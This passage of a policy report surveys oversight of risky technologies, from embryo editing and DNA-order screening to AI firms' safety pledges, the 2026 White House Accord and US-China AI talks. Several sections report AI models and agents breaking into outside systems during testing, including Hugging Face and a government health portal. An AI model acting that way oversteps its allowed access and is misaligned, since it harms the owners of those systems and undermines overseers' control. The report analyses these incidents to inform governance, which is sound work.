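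In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. The charge was "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The court also convicted two colleagues. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including two CRISPR pioneers, called for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. They wanted governments to promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide whether to allow it, once it had given notice and consulted others. They preferred voluntary pledges to a treaty. Some other scientists thought a moratorium too rigid and wanted to define the standards that a first trial would have to meet. Governments never adopted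 the proposal. In 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

By then investors had become interested. *In vitro* fertilisation accounted for about 96,000 American births in 2023, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, and the entrepreneur Lucas Harrington estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. He went on to co-found Preventive, a San Francisco company that has raised $30 million. According to The Independent, its backers are Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; his husband, Oliver Mulherin; and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

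Hunt counts 70 countries with laws against heritable editing. The United States restricts it indirectly, through a yearly spending law that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept applications that involve edited embryos. Any human trial needs the FDA's permission. The ban lapses unless Congress renews it. Privately funded laboratory work remains lawful, as Jewish World Review reported.

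A company can also look for a country without such a law. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, planned to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) reported in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that another company, Preventive, was working towards the birth of an edited child. Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates for its tests, according to The Independent. The company denied the report and said it was doing only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*.

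A company that carried out such a plan would be more like a country that never joined a treaty than one that violated it. He Jiankui worked in a country that could imprison him, but a clinic in a country with no ban would break no local law. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by requiring its members to apply its ban to their citizens even when they are abroad. No comparable treaty covers embryo editing, and an American law that only stops the FDA from reading applications does not apply to a clinic abroad. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the law professor Alta Charo calls the likely result "genome-editing tourism" and says it is what she fears next.

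Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics, a New York company with similar aims, shut down in March 2026. The companies cited money problems and internal conflict, and there is no sign that a regulator forced either to close. The bans may still have contributed, since investors have reason to hesitate to fund a product that is illegal to sell in the largest markets.

Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, later started Origin Genomics. When NPR visited in September 2026, Origin was testing gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie hopes to produce enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the FDA ban, and argues that withholding a safe treatment from people with inherited diseases would be unethical. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, suspects that the new companies' real aim is to sell improved babies, but Tie denies this.

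Scientific progress has also helped the companies. In two studies published in 2026, researchers edited embryos by changing single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Scientists told Hunt that significant obstacles remained before anyone could safely edit an embryo meant for pregnancy. The 2015 norm rested partly on the technique being unsafe, so every gain in safety weakens that argument and makes the norm depend more on ethical objections, on which people disagree more. A single breach by a company would be serious, but the immediate danger would be to the children it helped create and their descendants, and it would not kill people around the world.

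### Selling synthetic DNA

A single breach could do far more harm in the market for synthetic DNA. Biologists who need a gene can send its sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. This led private companies to start taking steps against misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

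DNA suppliers' main precaution is to screen each order against databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a supplier finds a worrying match, it checks who the customer is, where they work and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to fill the order. In 2009 five companies, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, Geneart, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common screening protocol. By one estimate, members account for about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis.

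Screening DNA orders costs money, causes delays and sometimes means turning a customer away. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. Suppliers who screen are at a greater disadvantage as DNA gets cheaper. If screening adds $5 to every order, it raises the cost of a $100 gene by 5 per cent and that of a $20 gene by 25 per cent. Suppliers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by skipping screening even though all would be better off if everyone screened.

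In October 2023 researchers at MIT tested the industry by ordering DNA from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. According to DC Journal, 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Only one company recognised the hazard and asked for proof that a biosafety committee had approved the work. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the test, argued in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that obtaining this material without authorisation should be "exceedingly hard".

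Outside the consortium, 24 of 25 suppliers shipped the order, so members did hardly any better. Similarly, membership in Responsible Care brought no measurable reduction in pollution. A single round of orders cannot show how suppliers perform in general, and some may have improved since. But IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy published in June 2026, reports that its writers received part of the Ebola virus genome in 2025 without being asked any questions. Turning such DNA into a virus takes skill and equipment.

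Prominent suppliers have responded to such concerns by asking for regulation. Gammack calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to make screening compulsory, because one supplier's failure can undo the work of all the others. Large American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. It would benefit them by imposing the same costs on their cheaper competitors. DuPont similarly preferred an ozone treaty that also bound European producers. This benefit does not make the proposal wrong, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry capture of regulators among the risks.

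### From guidance to binding rules

From 2010, American guidance on screening DNA orders was voluntary. In April 2024 the White House made federal funding for the life sciences conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and the new policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

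NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* describes a policy that will require laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an attacker. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

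This approach relies on federal funding, as NIH's action against Cline did. It has better means of detecting a breach, but it also leaves out private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money, and they can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A supplier with many federally funded customers has good reason to seek certification, but one that sells only to buyers without federal funding gains nothing from it.

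*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt also welcomed the policy but found some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. She regards screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics. Those measures would also help against state weapons programmes, since a government can avoid screening by making its own DNA.

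Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result in its next session.

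Britain and the European Union have moved more slowly towards binding rules. EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (May 2026) described both as still taking steps towards screening requirements.

| | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| **US policy, November 2026** | Purchases only from certified suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
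| **Bills in the US Congress** | Screening by all suppliers | Nobody unless Congress passes one |
| **UK guidance, October 2024** | Screening of orders and customers | Nobody |
| **EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025** | Checks by suppliers of sensitive biological products | Nobody until the Parliament and member governments adopt it |

Even without a treaty, Hopkins expects that American rules may lead foreign companies to adopt screening so they can keep selling to American buyers. The ozone agreement's trade rules worked in a similar way, but outsiders risked losing nearly every market, while suppliers that don't meet the American rules would lose only one group of customers.

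Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on DNA security, aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face a 72 per cent chance of discovery, but a buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would face almost none. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Chayes and Chayes recommended openness about each party's conduct to improve compliance, but publishing a list of careless DNA suppliers would also help attackers find them.

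## AI companies' safety promises, 2023 to 2026

AI companies also began with voluntary commitments. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, four months after the open letter that called for a pause. Eight more signed that September, and Apple did in July 2024.

The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could claim that the promises did not apply to it. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one. The White House never set up a way to check whether the companies kept their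 promises.

### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

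The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies 41 per cent.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

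A score of zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing. Public reporting was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help someone steal their models. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they have little to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points for security, and Wang and colleagues conclude that others could probably disclose more without putting their models at risk.

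High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated content, partly because half of them had no models that produce sound or images and so passed automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government by letting its testers examine their models.

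Some companies did little more than a promise literally required. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report bugs, but excluded reports of "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the promise was worded so vaguely that such a programme arguably complied.

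Companies that did what they had promised may not have done so because of the promise. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. This would be a selection effect like the one von Stein found among countries that signed the payments rule. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies after the 2024 election whether they would keep their pledges. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

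### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than earlier ones. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state which risks the company considered intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the intolerable level. Four more companies joined later.

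Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. An earlier copy of the list also named Nvidia as having published nothing, so at least one signatory published late. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished its framework in August 2025.

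The record is better than it appears from the count of 12 out of 20, because the American companies with the most capable models all published frameworks. But three of the six companies that published nothing are Chinese developers that compete with those American companies, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

AI companies decide for themselves which risks their published frameworks treat as intolerable, much as chemical companies set their own targets for cutting pollution under Responsible Care. They can also revise those frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can improve a policy as companies learn, but it also lets a company remove a rule it would otherwise break.

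### Promises that depend on competitors

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, except in extreme emergencies. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI had already made some of its promises conditional in April 2025, when it added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

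Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to study the most advanced models. The company was raising the objection from the start of this report against its own promise. Anthropic also replaced the pledge with regular public reports on risk, which give outsiders more to examine. OpenAI reasoned that one company's strict safeguards do little good once people can get an equally dangerous system elsewhere.

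Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. A leading AI company nearly always has a competitor close behind, so Anthropic's new condition exempts it in most of the situations where the old promise would have restrained it. Critics also fear that clauses like OpenAI's let the least careful developer lower everyone's standards. Each company judges for itself whether a competitor's system is riskier, so two companies with such clauses could each cite the other to justify lowering their own standards.

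Conditional restraint can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so making a safety promise conditional is not in itself a mistake. But a developer that cares little about safety loses little when OpenAI relaxes its own safeguards. The clause therefore gives other developers little reason to behave better, though it does protect OpenAI from being undercut.

The conditions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which both companies had accepted and which made no exception for competitors' behaviour. The companies did not necessarily break those commitments, however, because each chose its own definition of intolerable risk and could loosen it and still comply.

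### Pauses without a treaty

Both companies paused or delayed some of their work anyway in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and the use of software tools by its most capable models. It also decided not to release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

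No treaty or contract between the companies required any of this, and competitors could keep training. The pauses show that a company competing for profit can stop on its own.

The pauses followed discoveries that the companies' own models had broken into outside computer systems during testing or training, and this timing suggests that the incidents were the main cause. It is harder to tell whether commercial motives also contributed. Both companies sell models that customers connect to their own computers, so a reputation for losing control of their models would hurt sales. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

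Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the pauses, but the best-known suit came too late to explain the first ones. On 29 September, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over one of the attacks. The prospect of federal law probably mattered less, since President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development. Written promises cannot explain much, because Anthropic paused only months after weakening its commitment to pause.

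These incidents had identifiable victims, who could trace the intrusion to a company and complain or sue. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, there might be no such warning before the harm was done. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will react to direct threats to themselves, but weaker evidence that they would stop before a first disaster. The pauses were also either short or so recent that their full cost was still unclear.

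### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence.) Trump called the accord "morally binding", AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

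| Clause | What the companies undertake | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening** | To be responsible for developing their technology safely | What counts as safe |
| **Internal controls** | To monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them hacking into systems | How strong the controls must be |
| **Internal team** | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
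| **External auditor** | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who qualifies, what they test and who sees the results |
| **Board committee** | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | What directors must do about a serious problem |
| **Meetings** | To meet regularly and set standards | Which standards, and by when |
| **Future law** | Nothing, but "it may make sense to codify these steps" | Whether the companies would support a law |
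| **Closing** | To carry out the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them | What happens if they don't |

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, found the wording evasive. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers of controls. Martin argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that such a statement was false. He adds that "will" appears only in the promise to hold meetings.

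That reading omits the closing clause, in which the companies wrote that each of them was "committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a promise in ordinary English, however vague its contents, and a company that introduced no controls at all would plainly have broken it.

AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compared the accord with the 2023 commitments. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those commitments, told Sanger that officials knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. President Biden therefore followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked. Sanger also reported that the companies had agreed to embed outside experts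 who could raise the alarm, but the clauses the White House published mention only an external auditor or evaluator.

### Four standards and two deadlines

Martin suggests judging the accord by the standard his former committee, CFIUS, must apply to its agreements with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

The accord originally set no deadlines. The White House announced several after the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. By 31 December, each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for the controls and would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

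Whether the accord would work depends on the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached systems outside their test environments, so the controls address a real danger. But the companies are free to define the scope of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, so a company could comply fully with controls that catch very little.

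The new deadlines make it possible to check parts of the accord. On 1 January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and which one. Finding out whether the controls work is much harder. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the companies need not publish the audits, and that the accord sets no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and had only 28 days after the meeting to hire one, which favours auditors who are available over better ones.

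The government has not settled who will monitor the agreement. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. The December meeting suggests that officials are following the companies' progress, but the agreement gives them no right to examine a model or read an audit. Congressman Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That would give officials some way to know if a company had ignored a warning.

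The accord fails the last standard outright, because it has no penalty for violations. Martin's main complaint is that the companies' commercial incentives are unchanged. They will move money and computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe only if safety is as profitable, or if a safety failure would cost them more than they earn by racing ahead. Responsible Care's outside auditors are a discouraging precedent.

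Making these promises legally binding would not guarantee enforcement either. Agreements with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) are binding, but the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the committee had no documented committee-wide process for deciding when to act against violators. Officials said this had made it hard to respond to some violations.

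### When breaking a promise breaks the law

A voluntary commitment can have legal consequences once a company advertises it. American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that tells the public one thing and does another. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises. It then violated the order and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue for 2018.

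The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first has to obtain an order, and large penalties follow if the company breaks it. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order. Enforcement also works best on precise statements. The FTC could test a claim that an outside auditor had examined a model before release, but it would struggle to prove that controls were not "robust". And because the law punishes false statements, a cautious company may promise less.

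A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and employees who reveal dangers have legal protection. These rules make violations more likely to be detected, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than a day's sales. A company may loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

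New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers have also considered rules for frontier developers.

OpenAI wants a single national law. In June 2026 it published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which lists the White House commitments among the foundations to build on. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws for the whole country (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A national law would bind OpenAI's American competitors too. It could also leave the company with weaker rules than some states might later write.

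### What a 3 per cent fine would deter

The European Union's AI Act has the largest fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Companies can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following a code of practice, which includes a chapter on safety. The blogger thezvi reported in *The Week in AI Governance* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral had agreed to sign the code, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but because the other companies signed, a regulator can use some of their own promises as evidence.

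Suppose a company has a yearly turnover of $20 billion, which makes the largest fine $600 million, or about 11 days' sales. If skipping a safety test lets it release a model early and earn an extra $300 million, breaking the rule pays on average unless the chance of the full fine is at least 50 per cent. If the Commission typically imposed half the maximum, a company certain to be caught would still break even. If the gain were above $600 million, breaking the rule would be profitable even after the maximum fine.

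Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. Martin cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 1,000 per cent in 2025 to $4.6 billion, and that its operating loss was $8 billion. The maximum fine on that revenue would be $138 million, less than 2 per cent of the loss. That is not a trivial sum, but a company that can raise enough money to cover such losses could easily pay it.

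The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing European customers for a few months could cost a developer far more than 3 per cent of its turnover. Such an order would resemble the shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant more than a fine. But regulators may hesitate to issue one, because many European businesses would lose a tool they depend on.

Neither measure would deter a company that expected one breakthrough to put it permanently ahead.

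### Pacing the frontier and antitrust law

In mid-September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of new models until safeguards could catch up. He wanted the government to regulate every American frontier developer, with compulsory disclosure and outside audits. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, posted "Dario is right". Two weeks later, all three companies signed the accord. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that it has no clause about pace.

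Amodei also proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company permanently instead of visiting to inspect a finished model. Anthropic committed to having them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. They could notice a danger during training, when stopping is easier and the model has not yet reached the public. Sanger traces the idea to the IAEA's nuclear inspectors. But those inspectors work for an international agency, and a government that expels them has to explain itself to other governments. An evaluator whom the company selects and can dismiss is in a weaker position. Evaluators may also have to rely on what the company tells them, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did.

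A joint slowdown also faces a legal obstacle. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a cartel. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. AI companies run less legal risk by sharing methods for testing models than by agreeing not to release new models before a set date.

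Amodei therefore asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions for work on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on an accord that provides for regular meetings could signal that federal officials would not bring antitrust cases over them. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly been in talks already. But a signal from the White House would not change the law, and a lasting exemption would have to come from Congress. Without one, state attorneys general and private companies could still bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

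There are good reasons to make any such exemption narrow. The largest developers would gain from agreeing to spend less on new models, or from writing safety standards that smaller companies could not afford to meet. Smaller laboratories already had reason to be suspicious. In August, Nolan (2026) reported their complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, just after the White House met the leading companies to discuss rules for frontier models.

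A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey a public rule are not conspiring. A cautious company would also not have to slow down alone. But an American law would not cover developers abroad, and Business Standard reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China.

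## Agreements between states on AI

The American and Chinese governments would need an agreement to limit developers in both countries. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions. These commitments do not limit what either country may build.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

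The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegates treated that danger as theoretical and turned to American limits on chip sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

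That November, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. Neither leader probably wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so they probably gave up little by making the promise. Downs and colleagues would call it a shallow agreement.

The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers could have exploited it. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks,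 held the first session in September.

At a summit in Washington that month, the two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement of this. The two texts match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next session was set for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

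Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent also described the agreement in several ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but a general could satisfy the second by approving an offensive and leaving every later decision to software. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*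 (2026), reported only that Xi wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

| | What they agreed | Agreed way to check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear statement, November 2024** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| **Dialogue, September 2026** | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI | None needed, since a missed meeting is obvious | None |
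| **Incident channel, September 2026** | A line for reporting AI incidents | None announced | None announced |
| **Shenzhen understanding, November 2026** | Human involvement in military decisions | None announced | None announced |

The Shenzhen understanding would be hard to verify even if both governments wanted to. The same drone can wait for an officer's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. After an attack, outsiders could not tell whether an officer had weighed the machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

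After the trip, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### The case for talking, and its limits

The incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. In 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a similar agent got into the controls of a Chinese power grid, Beijing might assume Washington had sent it. An early warning could prevent retaliation. The channel could work without penalties because both governments have good reason to avoid a fight over an accident.

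But a government caught carrying out a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. A convincing warning would need evidence, which might reveal secrets about the model. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

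Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. That cooperation could plausibly start with keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, an interest the two governments already share and one that Bessent named as an aim of the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while they were still in an arms race.

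Agreements may achieve little because each government still wants to beat the other. Bessent said the human-control agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He called American laboratories' lead the country's best protection and added, "There's no turning back on this" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said it needed watching.

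China's government sounds more cautious, but it has not offered to slow down either. Xi has called for keeping AI under human control, and his foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A government could pursue both goals while building more powerful models as fast as possible. Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

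Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Officials on both sides who expect to win the race do not see it as a prisoner's dilemma, so they see mutual restraint as giving up a victory. The two sides cannot both win, but neither will learn from talks about incidents that its expectation is wrong.

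### Chip smuggling and the limits of enforcement

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which slows a rival without requiring its consent. These export controls are American law rather than an agreement. An American who exports the chips without a licence breaks that law, but China is not a party to it. The controls are still good evidence about enforcement, because smugglers can make large profits and the penalties include prison.

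In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Officials seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people in a case involving $3.9 million in payments from China.

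In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case. They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as part of the scheme, and that servers worth at least $510 million had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025.

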